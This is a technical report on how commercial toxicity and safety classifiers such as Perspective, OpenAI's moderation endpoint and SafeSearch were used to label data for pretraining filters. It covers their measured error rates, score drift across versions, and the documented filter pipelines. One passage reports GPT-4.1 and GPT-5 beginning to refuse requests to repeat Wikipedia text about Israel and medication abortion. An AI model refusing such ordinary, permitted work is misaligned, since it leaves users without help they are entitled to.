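Perspective missed three-quarters of the hateful sentences in ToxiGen and more than half of those in SBIC. OpenAI's reported miss rate of 33% on ToxiGen is doubtful. Half the sentences were hateful, so a 33% miss rate and a 6% false-positive rate would mean an accuracy of about 81%. The audit gives 70%, which fits a miss rate of around 54%. Google's miss rates were low because it flagged a large share of all texts, hateful or not.

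Perspective missed most of the hateful sentences in ToxiGen partly because its threshold was too high. Its AUC was 0.83, so it usually scored a hateful sentence above a harmless one, and its false positive rate was only 1%, which left room to lower the threshold. A developer training a second filter can preserve Perspective's ranking by using the raw scores instead of converting them to yes-or-no labels first.

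The choice of test set matters as much as the choice of service. Jigsaw reports AUCs of 0.97 to 0.99 for Perspective on its own held-out data. The audit found 0.97 on Civil Comments, a dataset Jigsaw published, but 0.70 to 0.83 on the other three sets. Perspective's training data may have included some of the Civil Comments test items. Even if it didn't, good results on comments like those Jigsaw trained on are a weak guide to performance on other text.

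The labels in the test sets are also open to dispute. Two members of the team read a sample of Perspective's errors and judged that 13% of its supposed false positives were hateful and that 11% of its supposed misses were not. They were unsure about roughly another eighth of each group, and found the labels in ToxiGen especially questionable. The true error rates are therefore probably somewhat lower than the table shows, but disagreements on this scale would not account for a miss rate of 75%.

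In their 2026 review, Hartmann and colleagues cite tests on real-world data in which Perspective detected hate speech very poorly but still beat academic models. A team led by their co-author Manuel Tonneau ran the tests. A developer who chose an academic classifier over Perspective might therefore have ended up with worse labels.

### Suspected causes

One possible cause is reliance on surface cues, words that tend to accompany abuse without being abusive. The 2024 audit hid words and rescored each sentence to estimate how much each word raised or lowered the score. Group names such as "gay" and "black" contributed to false positives, and pleasant words such as "lucky", "brave" and "health" contributed to false negatives. Nogara and colleagues cite a study in which well-known antisemitic code words substantially lowered a message's Perspective score, and another in which just reordering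 a sentence changed its score.

Unbalanced training data can produce such cues, as Jigsaw's work on "gay" showed. Kim and colleagues found a similar effect for dialect when they retrained the kind of model behind NSFW-T. With only standard English in the training data, the false positive rate for dialects differed from the rate for standard English by 11 percentage points on average, but results varied a lot between runs. When 1% of the examples were in dialect, the gap nearly disappeared. The task was easy because the harmful prompts came from a risk benchmark and the harmless ones from photo captions, so a model could tell them apart by style. On real web text, 1% might not be enough. The experiment also doesn't explain OpenAI's results, because the retrained models over-flagged harmless dialect and OpenAI's endpoint did not.

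The raters are another possible cause. Sap and colleagues asked paid workers, about three-quarters of them white, whether tweets in African-American English could offend anyone. Without further information, workers said yes for 42.5% of the tweets. The figure fell to 33.1% when the task included the likely dialect, and to 30.1% when it drew attention to the author's likely race. The drop shows that a line of background information, which Perspective's raters did not get, can change the labels a classifier learns from. It does not show which set of answers was right, because some workers may have answered more leniently to avoid seeming prejudiced.

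Missing context affects the classifier as well as the raters, but adding it may not reliably help. Hartmann and colleagues cite studies in which information about the sender or the conversation improved moderation, but Jigsaw found no improvement in its own experiment with the previous comment. The results may depend on the kind of context. For a reclaimed slur, knowing who is speaking could help more than knowing the previous comment.

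### Why outsiders cannot settle the question

An outsider can measure a gap in scores by sending the service pairs of texts that differ in one respect. The reason for the gap is much harder to find, because different causes can produce the same score. Suppose Perspective gives a harmless sentence in African-American English a high score. Raters unfamiliar with the dialect may have labelled similar sentences as toxic. The instruction to judge whether a comment might make someone leave a discussion may have led even raters who knew the dialect to do so. Or the raters may have judged every comment fairly, but the training data contained the dialect mostly in heated arguments.

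A researcher would need to change one factor at a time to separate these causes, by giving the same comments to different raters, rewriting the instructions or rebalancing the data, and then retraining the model. Jigsaw could do this for "gay" because it had the comments, the labels and the model. Outsiders can run such experiments on Jigsaw's published datasets, but results from their own models would only suggest what happened in the live service, which was trained on millions of private records. Jigsaw has not published the demographics of its raters. The word-by-word analysis in the 2024 audit can identify which word raised a score, but not why the model learned to react to it.

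Other providers disclose less. The audit found no description of how Amazon's, Microsoft's or OpenAI's service defines hate speech in practice. Little research had examined commercial services other than Perspective before the audit, in which Google's and Microsoft's services often did worse than Perspective. Some services are also hard to test from outside. François, Péran and colleagues (2025), in *A Different Approach to AI Safety*, note that Microsoft's Azure service and GPT-4, used as a safety filter, do not return the probability scores that some standard accuracy measures require. Without those scores, an auditor can count errors at the provider's threshold but cannot tell whether a different threshold would close a gap in error rates between two groups.

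## How toxicity scores change over time

A provider can replace the model behind a toxicity service at any time, and the same text may then get a different score. This change is called drift. Because of drift, a second filter depends on when its developer collected the proxy labels as well as on which service supplied them.

### Why providers retrain, and why users may not notice

Providers have reason to retrain their models when people invent new slurs and coded expressions, customers ask for more languages, or researchers find biases. OpenAI's *Omni-moderation information for developers* describes one such repair to an early version of the company's moderation model. OpenAI added 69,000 synthetic examples, some built from templates that produced a hateful sentence when filled with a demographic group and a harmless one when filled with a random object, such as a black blanket. The model's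 detection of hateful content improved from 0.417 to 0.551 on a measure that combines precision and recall, where 1 is perfect.

Users' programs send text to a service through an endpoint, a fixed web address. When the provider replaces the model behind that address, requests and responses usually keep the same format, so the programs keep running. Perspective's responses included no version number, and users could not request an earlier model. Jigsaw announced some changes in an online group but told members that it could not notify them of every update. Users could detect unannounced changes only by sending the same texts again and comparing the new scores with saved ones.

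### Rescoring RealToxicityPrompts

Pozzobon, Ermis and colleagues (2023), in *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research*, ran this test on the *RealToxicityPrompts* dataset, which contains about 100,000 sentences from web pages. The dataset's creators used Perspective to pick 25,000 sentences from each quarter of the score range, then split each sentence into a prompt and a continuation and scored the two parts separately. To test a language model, researchers give it the prompts and measure the toxicity of what it writes next.

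The published scores date from before September 2020. Pozzobon and colleagues sent the same texts to Perspective again in February 2023.

| | Published scores | Scores in February 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Toxic prompts (above 0.5) | 21,744 | 11,676 |
| Non-toxic prompts | 77,272 | 87,475 |
| Average prompt score | 0.29 | 0.19 |
| Whole sentences from 0 to 0.25 | about 25,000 | 48,600 |
| Whole sentences from 0.25 to 0.5 | about 25,000 | 25,796 |
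| Whole sentences from 0.5 to 0.75 | about 25,000 | 19,719 |
| Whole sentences from 0.75 to 1 | about 25,000 | 5,228 |

The paper reports a 49% fall in toxic prompts, and Hartmann and colleagues repeat that figure in their 2026 review, but the counts in the paper's table imply 46%. About 10,000 prompts changed from toxic to non-toxic, and 232 changed from non-toxic to toxic.

Many of the largest changes look like corrections. The score for the opening of a sentence about an Indonesian football club called Semen Padang fell from 0.87 to 0.01, and the score for "Arthropods are invertebrate animals that" fell from 0.84 to 0.11. Scores for prompts about Bitcoin and internet-connected devices also dropped sharply. Most of the prompts whose scores rose the most contained swear words, often fused into longer words. This pattern would fit a switch from a model that looks up whole words to one that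 processes individual characters, like Jigsaw's Charformer, but Pozzobon and colleagues had no access to the models and could not establish the cause.

Part of the fall probably comes from how the dataset's creators chose the sentences. Toxic text is rare on the web, so the 25,000 sentences in the top score band probably included many harmless ones that the model overrated. A new model with different mistakes will score many of those lower, even if it is no more lenient overall. The 46% fall is therefore a poor estimate of how much scores fell on ordinary web text. But selection cannot explain the whole fall, because scores also fell for text that language models had written and that nobody had picked by score.

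Perspective's other scores also changed. The team measured how far each set of scores would have to shift, on average, to turn the old distribution into the new one. This distance was 0.097 for toxicity, 0.153 for severe toxicity and 0.189 for threats. A developer using the threat score to find violent text would have faced about twice as much drift as one using the toxicity score.

### Rankings that changed without any new text

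The Holistic Evaluation of Language Models (HELM), a public benchmark run from Stanford, compares models on the same 1,000 prompts. Each model generates five continuations per prompt, and Perspective scores them. HELM added models over several months and kept each model's original scores, so its table mixed results from different versions of Perspective.

In April 2023 Pozzobon and colleagues rescored the stored continuations of all 37 HELM models. HELM's main measure is the share of continuations that count as toxic. On toxic prompts, this share changed for 13 models, which caused 24 changes in the ranking. The ranking runs from least to most toxic. OpenAI's text-curie-001 fell from 10.7% to 9.0% and moved from 35th place to 23rd. OpenAI's text-davinci-002 stayed at 10.1% but dropped three places because other models overtook it.

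Small changes in score could cause large changes in rank, because less than two percentage points separated the models in 17th and 34th place after rescoring. The least toxic models hardly moved. HELM still separated clean models from toxic ones, but its ranking of models with similar scores was unreliable.

Drift had a larger effect on UDDIA, a method that steers a language model away from toxic output as it writes. The UDDIA paper reported an expected maximum toxicity of 33.2%, which is the highest score among 25 continuations of each prompt, averaged over all prompts. Pozzobon and colleagues rescored the same continuations and got 23.6%. The paper was only a few months old, and they found no announcement from Perspective that would explain the difference. The paper had also taken its figures for rival methods from an earlier paper. When Pozzobon and colleagues rescored everything, UDDIA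 looked worse relative to its rivals than it had in the published comparison, despite its lower score.

This kind of drift can make a training-data filter look effective when it is not. According to the Montreal AI Ethics Institute's summary of the study, GPT-3's expected maximum toxicity on toxic prompts fell from 0.75 to 0.62 between the two scorings. If a developer had filtered a corpus, trained a model that behaved exactly like GPT-3, and compared its 2023 score with the figure published in 2020, toxicity would have appeared to fall by 0.13 even though the filter had no effect.

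Researchers often kept the published scores for the prompts and obtained new scores only for the continuations. The peer-reviewed version of the study calls this incorrect because the two sets of scores come from conflicting versions of the service. Models looked less toxic this way than when the team rescored everything, especially on toxic prompts, probably because the old labels kept thousands of mild prompts in the toxic group, and mild prompts tend to produce mild continuations.

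### Drift in other commercial services

Other commercial classifiers have also changed over time, as Perspective did. In *HAPI*, Chen, Jin and colleagues (2022) repeatedly sent standard test sets to services from Google, Microsoft, Amazon, IBM and smaller companies between 2020 and 2022. The services recognised speech, emotions in faces, objects in photographs, printed text, names and the sentiment of reviews. None of them scored toxicity, so the study shows how common drift is among commercial classifiers but not how large it is in moderation services.

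Performance changed in more than 60% of the 63 combinations of service and dataset. The change in accuracy was often much smaller than the share of answers that changed. On recordings of spoken digits, the accuracy of IBM's speech service rose by about 4 percentage points in a year, but 20.6% of its answers changed, apparently because the update corrected many errors and introduced others. Amazon's sentiment service changed about 10% of its answers on film reviews, while its accuracy moved by only about one percentage point. In a chain of proxy labels, the changed answers matter more than the accuracy, because a filter trained on the new answers would remove different pages even if it made the same number of mistakes.

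Confidence scores also changed. Microsoft's speech service became 31.7% more confident on the spoken digits while its accuracy fell by 1.5%. A user who accepted answers above a fixed confidence level would have accepted more answers from a slightly worse model. Updates made Google's speech service more accurate overall but widened its accuracy gap between accents. Several services barely changed. For example, Google's and Baidu's sentiment services gave nearly identical answers throughout.

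*Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* (Dai, Lurie and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that sends Wikipedia text on 421 social topics to OpenAI's moderation endpoint and several language models every two weeks. The unannounced changes it highlights came from the language models. GPT-4.1 began refusing more requests to repeat text about Israel in August 2025, and GPT-5 began refusing text about medication abortion in early September. These changes are weak evidence of drift in the moderation endpoint because they were in refusals, not toxicity scores, and a language model's answers can vary between runs. They do show that testing every two weeks can date a change to within a short period, which a comparison between 2020 and 2023 cannot do.

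### What OpenAI's version names fix in place

OpenAI offers its moderation model under an alias, omni-moderation-latest, which the company can point at a new model at any time, and under a dated snapshot, omni-moderation-2024-09-26. The page *omni-moderation-latest* in OpenAI's documentation lists the snapshot and explains that snapshots let users lock in a version. *Moderations*, OpenAI's technical reference for the endpoint, still lists the dated name as an accepted choice. Hartmann and colleagues' criticism that OpenAI offers the model under a single alias is therefore incomplete.

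A developer has to know to request a specific dated model. The code examples and sample response in OpenAI's *Moderation* guide all use the alias instead of a dated model name. A developer who copied an example and saved responses like the sample would have no record of which dated model produced the labels. The guide warns that OpenAI plans to upgrade the model continuously and that rules based on its scores "may need recalibration over time".

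An upgrade can also change what a score means. In September 2024, OpenAI replaced its text-only moderation model with one based on GPT-4o. OpenAI's *Upgrading the Moderation API with our new multimodal moderation model* states that the new model covers more kinds of harm and that its scores reflect the likelihood that content belongs in a category. A score of 0.5 from the old model is therefore not interchangeable with a 0.5 from the new one, even in a category that kept its name.

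A dated name protects a developer only while the provider keeps the model running. OpenAI's earlier service offered two aliases, one ending in "latest" and the other in "stable". OpenAI's model page shows that both pointed to the same version, text-moderation-007. The company has since deprecated that version, and access ended in October 2025. A developer who had recorded the exact version would still know which model made the labels but could no longer use it.

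### What drift does to a chain

A second filter preserves the first labeller's behaviour from when the developer collected the labels. Suppose the clinic's page from the earlier example scored 0.83 in 2020, and an update in 2022 lowered the score to 0.20. A filter trained on the 2020 scores would keep discarding pages like it. Pozzobon and colleagues found that words such as "sex", "black" and "white" were common in prompts that moved from toxic to non-toxic, so a filter trained on 2020 labels might still flag text containing them too often.

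Anyone who keeps a copy of a frozen filter can reproduce its decisions years later, but the filter misses slurs coined after its training. If an auditor scores the same pages with the filter and with the current service and the scores disagree, the auditor cannot easily tell whether the filter was a poor copy of the service or the service has changed since the filter was trained.

Labels that a developer gathers over several months can come from different versions of the provider's model. If the provider updates the model halfway through and the pages are in random order, half of the sexual-health pages might be labelled "harmful" and the other half "harmless". The filter would then learn a weaker form of the old error. The result is worse if the pages are ordered by content. If a developer labels medical sites in spring and forums in autumn, with an update in between, the change between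 versions will look like a difference between medical sites and forums in the filter's training data. Shuffling the pages before labelling avoids this second problem. To catch an update during labelling, the developer can resend a small fixed set of texts at intervals, much as Pozzobon and colleagues recommend for benchmarks like HELM.

Drift also changes which texts a fixed threshold flags. About 50,000 whole sentences in the original RealToxicityPrompts data scored at least 0.5, but by 2023 only 24,947 did. To flag about 50,000 again, a user would have had to lower the threshold to roughly 0.25, which 50,743 sentences reached. The adjustment needed on an ordinary corpus would be different and probably smaller, because the dataset's creators chose its sentences by score. Matching the number of flagged texts would not restore the original selection, because the new model ranks texts differently.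 A report that a developer "removed everything above 0.5" therefore doesn't specify which text was removed unless it also gives the model version or, for a service like Perspective, the date of scoring.

### The end of Perspective and what the archive keeps

Perspective will shut down after 31 December 2026, according to Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*. Jigsaw accepted requests for access or higher quotas only until February, and it offers no direct help with migration. It attributes the closure to advances in AI, lower demand for a standalone tool of this kind and its own shift to other problems. Filters trained on Perspective's scores can keep running after the shutdown, but nobody outside Google will be able to use the original service to score a disputed page.

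Between 22 May and 28 August 2026, Hartmann and colleagues sent 77 public datasets to Perspective and archived the scores for 5,897,618 of about 6.2 million text snippets. Most of the failures were in languages that Perspective did not support, such as Turkish and Finnish. The archive gives six scores for each snippet, including toxicity, insult and threat. It also records the time of each request as a substitute for the missing version number. It does not contain the texts, so users have to download the original datasets and match them by record identifier. Some social-media posts may no longer be available.

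The archive can answer several questions about the service as it was in mid-2026:

- **How much did scores drift?** RealToxicityPrompts is in the archive, so researchers can compare its scores from 2020, 2023 and 2026. Hartmann and colleagues leave this analysis to others.
- **Which errors remained at the end?** The archive includes HateCheck and Jigsaw's own template sentences about identity groups. Researchers can combine the scores with the datasets' labels and calculate error rates at any threshold.
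- **How closely does a second filter match the final service?** An auditor can run the filter on the same texts and compare, which makes the archive usable as a control set.

Two of the German datasets appear twice because the team scored separate public copies. If the team requested scores for the two copies at sufficiently different times, comparing the results for these roughly 13,000 texts could show whether German scores changed while the team was collecting the archive.

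The archive has no scores for new texts, so an auditor who wants to test how changing one word affects a sentence's score will be limited to variants already in the datasets. Most of those datasets consist of comments, social-media posts and material for testing language models. One large set comes from the Pile, an open pretraining corpus, but the archive contains only a small sample of the web pages that a pretraining filter has to classify.

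The archive also cannot show what scores Perspective returned to a developer training a filter in 2021. Finding that out requires scores someone saved at the time or the old model. Hartmann and colleagues have asked Jigsaw to release its model versions for each language, its instructions to raters and its remaining score distributions.

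## How commercial scores were used to train or tune a second filter

The Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory trained a pornography filter on labels from Perspective, a commercial service. For DataComp, a benchmark for image datasets, developers trained a filter on other material and used Google SafeSearch to choose its threshold.

### Perspective scores as training labels

The *InternLM2 Technical Report* (Cai, Cao and colleagues, 2024) describes the model's pornography filter in three sentences. The team labelled a sample of web pages with Perspective, fine-tuned the language model BERT on those labels (trained it further for this task), and used the resulting classifier to filter the corpus. They do not report which of Perspective's scores they used, how many pages they labelled, what thresholds they chose or how accurate the filter was. They write that they removed pages scoring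 below the threshold, which is either a mistake or a sign that the filter gave safer pages higher scores.

*WanJuan-CC* (Qiu, Lv and colleagues, 2024) fills in many of these gaps. It describes an English corpus that the same laboratory built from Common Crawl, and the two teams share many members. Both pipelines block about 13 million domains and exactly 36,289 words. Their pornography filters are therefore probably the same or closely related, though neither paper confirms this.

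The WanJuan-CC team built its filter in five steps:

1. It took a public list of 228,254 pornographic domains and drew 100,000 pages from those domains and 100,000 from all others.
2. It scored the pages with Perspective and labelled a page pornographic if the score was above 0.1.
3. It selected 30,000 pages to fine-tune BERT. (The wording could also mean 30,000 of each kind, or 60,000 in all.)
4. It had people label 4,000 pages by hand as a test set.
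5. It ran the filter over the whole deduplicated corpus and discarded every page that scored above 0.2.

The domain list was used to select pages for the sample, but their labels depended on their Perspective scores. A page from a pornographic site counted as harmless if it scored below 0.1. The clinic's page from the earlier example would have counted as pornography if it had scored above 0.1.

The paper does not explain how the team chose BERT's training pages from the 200,000, so it is unclear whether BERT would have learned that mistake. If the team kept only pages on which the domain list and Perspective agreed, it would have excluded the clinic's page, which has a high score but comes from an ordinary domain. If the team chose at random among the pages Perspective had labelled pornographic, the clinic's page could have stayed in with the wrong label.

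Qiu and colleagues give no reason for the cut-off of 0.1, which is far below the 0.5 to 0.8 that is common for Perspective's toxicity score. Perspective may have given many pornographic pages low scores, because it was trained on comments and apparently scored only the first 500 characters or so of each page. A low cut-off would catch more of those pages but also label more harmless pages as pornography.

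### What the hand-labelled pages reveal

On the 4,000 hand-labelled pages, at a threshold of 0.3, the filter had a recall of 99.2%, a precision of 79% and an accuracy of 87%. The paper does not give a false positive rate, but these three figures determine it. Let p be the share of test pages that were pornographic:

- correctly flagged pages = 0.992p
- wrongly flagged pages = 0.992p × 0.21 / 0.79 ≈ 0.264p
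- missed pages = 0.008p

Errors made up 13% of the test set, so 0.272p = 0.13 and p is about 0.48. Wrongly flagged pages were about 12.6% of the test set and harmless pages about 52%, so the false positive rate was about 24%. The team then ran the filter at a threshold of 0.2, where the false positive rate can only be the same or higher.

The filter must have done better on ordinary web pages than on the test set. At the final threshold it flagged 7.3% of the corpus, so it cannot have wrongly flagged much more than 7% of the harmless pages. The harmless pages in the test set were apparently harder to classify than average, perhaps because many came from pornographic sites. A cookie notice or terms-and-conditions page from such a site is harmless but may share much of its vocabulary with the rest of the site.

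The test therefore leaves precision on the open web unknown, and Qiu and colleagues do not estimate how much of the corpus was pornographic. If 1% was, at most about 14% of the flagged pages were pornography, and if 5% was, the figure could be as high as 68%.

The recall figure may also be too high. The paper's wording suggests that the 4,000 test pages came from the pages selected for training, and the paper does not state whether the team removed them before training BERT. A classifier usually performs better on pages it was trained on.

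Even so, because people supplied the labels, the test can expose errors that BERT copied from Perspective. The paper reports no comparison between the human labels and Perspective's scores for the same 4,000 pages, which would have shown how many of the errors began with Perspective and how many with BERT. This comparison would have taken little extra work, since the team presumably already had the scores.

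### From rude comments to pornography

Qiu and colleagues write that they used Perspective's "pornography content detection interface". Perspective has no score by that name, so they presumably used "sexually explicit", the closest of the seven Perspective scores the paper lists later.

The chain uses ratings of sexually explicit comments to decide whether a web page is pornographic, which is a different question. A crude insult in a comment thread can be sexually explicit without being pornography. A pornographic site may consist mostly of video titles, performers' names and links, with little of the language that Perspective's raters saw in comments.

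The WanJuan-CC paper defines pornography as data that contains explicit sexual content. Read strictly, that could include the clinic's instructions for putting on a condom. The paper does not reproduce the instructions given to the people who labelled the test pages. If they also read the definition strictly, removing the clinic's page would count as correct even in the human check.

WanJuan-CC is entirely English, but about 19% of InternLM2's pretraining text, measured in bytes, came from Chinese web pages. Cai and colleagues do not say whether Perspective labelled any Chinese pages or whether a filter trained on English pages also screened Chinese ones.

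### Perspective as the final examiner

The WanJuan-CC team also used Perspective to grade the finished corpus. It scored 100,000 random items from WanJuan-CC and as many from each of two other open web corpora, RedPajama and RefinedWeb. For each score, it plotted the percentage of items above every possible threshold and measured the area under the curve. (This is not the AUC used earlier to compare classifiers. If the thresholds run from 0 to 1, the area is just the average score multiplied by 100.)

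| Perspective score | WanJuan-CC | RedPajama | RefinedWeb |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sexually explicit | 1.28 | 2.19 | 2.42 |
| Toxicity | 3.45 | 4.02 | 4.48 |
| Insult | 1.83 | 2.16 | 2.39 |
| Threat | 1.02 | 1.31 | 1.19 |

WanJuan-CC scored lowest of the three corpora on all seven measures, and Qiu and colleagues conclude that it is safer. The comparison is partly circular for sexual content, because a filter trained on Perspective's labels tends to remove whatever Perspective scores highly. If Perspective overrates sexual-health pages, removing them lowers the average just as removing pornography does, so a filter that removed a good deal of medical writing could produce the same result as one that worked well. The comparison also does not isolate the filter's effect, because the corpora differ in their sources, block lists and quality filters.

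### SafeSearch and a single threshold

*DATACOMP* (Gadre, Ilharco and colleagues, 2023) made more limited use of a commercial service. The benchmark provides a pool of 12.8 billion captioned images from Common Crawl. Participants select part of the pool, train a standard model on their selection and compare results. Before releasing the pool, the team removed sexually explicit images with a small neural network.

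The team used SafeSearch to label 40,000 random images for evaluating this network and choosing its threshold, but did not train the network on SafeSearch labels. An image counted as explicit if SafeSearch rated it "likely" or "very likely" to be adult. The team reports three thresholds and chose 0.1. The last column below is calculated from the two columns before it.

| Threshold | Reported false positive rate, relative to SafeSearch | Images the filter flagged | Images SafeSearch flagged | Lowest possible false positive rate |
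|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 3.6% | 14.4% | 3.5% | 11% |
| 0.2 | 0.6% | 9.1% | 3.5% | 6% |
| 0.3 | 0.3% | 7.2% | 3.5% | 4% |

The reported figures are inconsistent. At a threshold of 0.1, even if the filter caught every image that SafeSearch flagged, it must also have flagged another 10.9% of all images. That is 11% of the images SafeSearch passed, three times the reported false positive rate. The paper may use "false positive rate" in an unusual sense, or one of the columns may be wrong. Gadre and colleagues also report high recall relative to SafeSearch but give no number.

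The team had downloaded about 16.8 billion images with captions, and the filter flagged twice as many images at a threshold of 0.1 as at 0.3. If the 40,000 images were representative, the lower threshold would remove about 1.2 billion more images from the pool.

Tuning a threshold passes on errors differently from training on labels. Suppose SafeSearch wrongly rated anatomical drawings as adult. A filter trained on its ratings could learn to flag anatomical drawings in particular. SafeSearch did not influence how DataComp's filter scored images, so the filter could not learn this error from it. But the team might have lowered the threshold to catch the drawings the filter seemed to miss, which would have discarded more images of every kind.

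The team also looked at images that SafeSearch rated "racy" and found them harmless, suggestive but not explicit, or already rated as adult, so it left the racy rating out of its definition. The paper does not state how many images the team reviewed.

### CLIP as an unnoticed first labeller

DataComp's image filter learned from about 682,000 images that LAION, a non-profit, had collected for its own dataset, LAION-5B. LAION avoided commercial services so that all its tools would be open, but the images' labels still came mostly from an automated system, OpenAI's CLIP model.

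CLIP learns from images and their captions to turn each image or piece of text into a list of numbers called an embedding. An image's embedding is close to the embedding of text that describes it. LAION chose keywords for five categories and collected images whose embeddings were close to those of the keywords. It added some pictures from two art and anime collections to the categories for drawings and hentai (sexually explicit anime).

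| Category | Images | Treated as |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 369,507 | Safe |
| Drawing | 39,026 | Safe |
| Porn | 207,969 | Unsafe |
| Sexy | 37,914 | Unsafe |
| Hentai | 28,134 | Unsafe |

CLIP therefore supplied the labels for at least 90% of the training images, because the neutral, porn and sexy categories contain nothing from the two added collections. In this report's terms, CLIP was the first labeller and LAION's classifier was the second filter. Gadre and colleagues retrained a modified version of that classifier on the same images and then tuned it with SafeSearch, so CLIP influenced their filter during training and SafeSearch influenced it during tuning.

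The filter also takes CLIP embeddings of the images as input. If CLIP places photographs of breastfeeding close to a keyword for pornography, those photographs may be labeled as pornography in the filter's training set. The filter can easily learn this mistake because their embeddings will also resemble those of real pornography. DataComp's participants then train new CLIP models on images that passed the filter, so one CLIP model's associations help determine the training data for later ones.

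Human review took place mainly at the testing stage. LAION assembled 1,000 test images per category and inspected them to check the labels. DataComp's version of the filter classified 97.4% of held-out test images correctly, compared with 96.1% for LAION's original. Neither figure is a good estimate of precision on web images, because three of LAION's five test categories, and so 60% of its test images, are unsafe, whereas SafeSearch rated only 3.5% of random web images as adult.

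The two sets of labels were also based on different definitions of "unsafe". LAION included "sexy" images, while DataComp's team chose not to count images that SafeSearch labelled "racy". The filter therefore learned a broader category than the one used to set its threshold. This may partly explain why the filter flagged 14.4% of images while SafeSearch flagged 3.5%.

### Filters that learned from Jigsaw's raters

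Several filters in these pipelines were trained on Jigsaw's human labels instead of Perspective's scores, which makes them shared-ancestry filters. For example, WanJuan-CC's toxicity filter is a BERT model fine-tuned on comments from a public Jigsaw competition. Each comment has six yes-or-no labels, such as "threat" and "insult", and the team treated a comment as toxic if any of the six applied. In testing, the filter reached a precision of 82% and a recall of 88% at a threshold of 0.5, but the team then ran it at 0.2, just as it had run its pornography filter below the tested threshold. The test set also consisted of comments, so the figures do not show how the filter performs on web pages.

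Dolma's developers also trained their two fastText classifiers on Jigsaw's comments. They scored each web page sentence by sentence and removed only the sentences above the threshold. The clinic's page might therefore have kept its opening hours but lost its advice on condoms. Most sentences scored close to 0 or close to 1. The developers chose a threshold of 0.4 over 0.0004 because the stricter one would have left them with too little text, not because of a measured error rate. One of the two classifiers detects "NSFW" text, so the construct can change between comments and web pages even without a commercial service.

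DataComp screened its captions with Detoxify, an open collection of classifiers trained on data from Jigsaw's competitions. Gadre and colleagues used the multilingual version and discarded an image if any of the seven scores for its caption was above 0.1. They had no human labels for the captions, so they checked examples by hand at several thresholds. Lowering the threshold from 0.1 to 0.01 would have raised the share of captions flagged as insults from 1.4% to 35%. Even at 0.1, some unsafe captions got through, and the classifier performed poorly on multilingual text, acronyms and innuendo.

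Detoxify and Perspective both return values between 0 and 1 for toxicity, severe toxicity, identity attacks, insults, threats and sexually explicit text. An auditor who finds columns with these names in a dataset cannot tell from the names alone which system produced them.

A filter whose training labels come from the same source as the commercial service's can also perform about as well as that service. The toxicity classifier in *Data, Data Everywhere*, trained on Jigsaw's labels, had an AUC of 0.83 on 500 human-labelled documents, compared with 0.85 for Perspective. The two systems' scores on web documents had a correlation of 0.8, so they broadly agreed but could still lead to different decisions about many individual pages. For toxicity, at least, a developer may gain little accuracy by training on Perspective's scores when Jigsaw's human labels are available.

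### How many chains are documented

Public documentation confirms few chains that start from a commercial service. WanJuan-CC and InternLM2 trained filters on Perspective's labels, but both projects come from the same laboratory and may share a single filter. DataComp used SafeSearch only to evaluate its filter and set the threshold.

*Data, Data Everywhere* trained DeBERTa, a relative of BERT, to sort web pages by subject, using one million web pages labeled by Google Cloud's Natural Language service and 500,000 Wikipedia articles. The 27 subjects include "Science", "Health" and "Adult", and the classifier acts as a safety filter only if someone uses the "Adult" label to remove pages. It matched human labels on 77.9% of 500 test pages, compared with 77.5% for Google's service. That is a difference of about two pages, so the classifier was about as accurate overall as the service. But 500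 pages spread over 27 subjects are too few to show much about its accuracy on "Adult" pages.

The same project used Perspective directly on Reddit conversations, removing those that scored 0.5 or more. A single corpus can therefore be filtered with a commercial service, a copy of a commercial service and a shared-ancestry filter, each applied to different text or used for a different task.

The table below shows what is known about each filter. In the last four rows, Jigsaw's human raters, rather than an automated system, provided the first labels.

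| Filter | First labeller | Labelled sample | Second filter | Threshold | Human check | Main gaps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WanJuan-CC, pornography | Perspective | 200,000 pages | BERT | 0.1 for labels, 0.2 for the filter | 4,000 labelled pages | Exact score used, choice of training pages |
| InternLM2, pornography | Perspective | Not given | BERT | Not given | None reported | Score used, accuracy |
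| DataComp, images | SafeSearch, for the threshold only | 40,000 images | Small network using CLIP embeddings | 0.1 | Review of some images | Recall, number of images reviewed |
| LAION-5B, images | CLIP | About 682,000 images | Small network using CLIP embeddings | Left to users | 5,000 test images | Any check of the training labels |
| *Data, Data Everywhere*, subject | Google Cloud Natural Language | 1 million pages | DeBERTa | None, picks a subject | 500 labelled pages | Accuracy on "Adult" |
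| WanJuan-CC, toxicity | None | Jigsaw comments | BERT | 0.2 | Jigsaw's labelled test comments | Accuracy on web pages |
| Dolma, hate and NSFW | None | Jigsaw comments | Two fastText classifiers | 0.4 | Look at the spread of scores | Backgrounds of Jigsaw's raters |
| DataComp, captions | None | Jigsaw comments | Detoxify | 0.1 | Spot checks | Error rates |
| *Data, Data Everywhere*, toxicity | None | 320,000 Jigsaw comments | DeBERTa | Not given | 500 labelled pages | Whether Perspective's scores guided any choices |

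Other projects can extend a chain by reusing its classifier. The subject classifier from *Data, Data Everywhere* is free to download, so another developer can remove "Adult" pages with it without using Google's service. That developer's records might list only the downloaded classifier, and an auditor would have to read the classifier's documentation to learn that Google's service labelled most of its training pages.

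## Large language models as the first labeller

In newer chains, a large language model replaces services such as Perspective. The developer writes a prompt defining what counts as harmful, and the model scores a sample of documents against it. The rest of the chain is unchanged. Developers can publish the prompt so that outsiders can see exactly what the model was told to look for. But outsiders can't tell from the prompt alone whether the model followed it or whether people would agree with the labels.

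### A policy anyone can read

In *Safety Pretraining*, Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) printed the full prompt behind their filter. They instruct the labeller to give each text the highest score that applies and a short reason.

| Score | Examples from the policy |
|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing unsafe, suitable for children |
| 1 | Mild swearing, a mention of alcohol |
| 2 | Medical, legal or financial advice without professional endorsement or a disclaimer |
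| 3 | Non-graphic sexual content, prejudiced remarks, brief mentions of self-harm |
| 4 | Slurs aimed at people, extremist beliefs, detailed references to illegal activities |
| 5 | Hate speech, threats, personal information disclosed without consent |

A developer can use this table to anticipate problems labelling the clinic's page about chlamydia and condoms. The policy makes no exception for health education, so a labeller that applies it literally could give the page a 3 for non-graphic sexual content. A more lenient labeller might classify the page as professional advice and give it a 0.

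The prompt's only worked example gives a score of 4, for "illegal activity", to a sentence saying that "we" should overthrow the government because it is corrupt. A filter trained on such labels might well discard revolutionary pamphlets, including some that schools teach. Scoring the sentence this way is a political choice, and readers of the prompt can at least object to it.

### From GPT-4o-mini's scores to a filter

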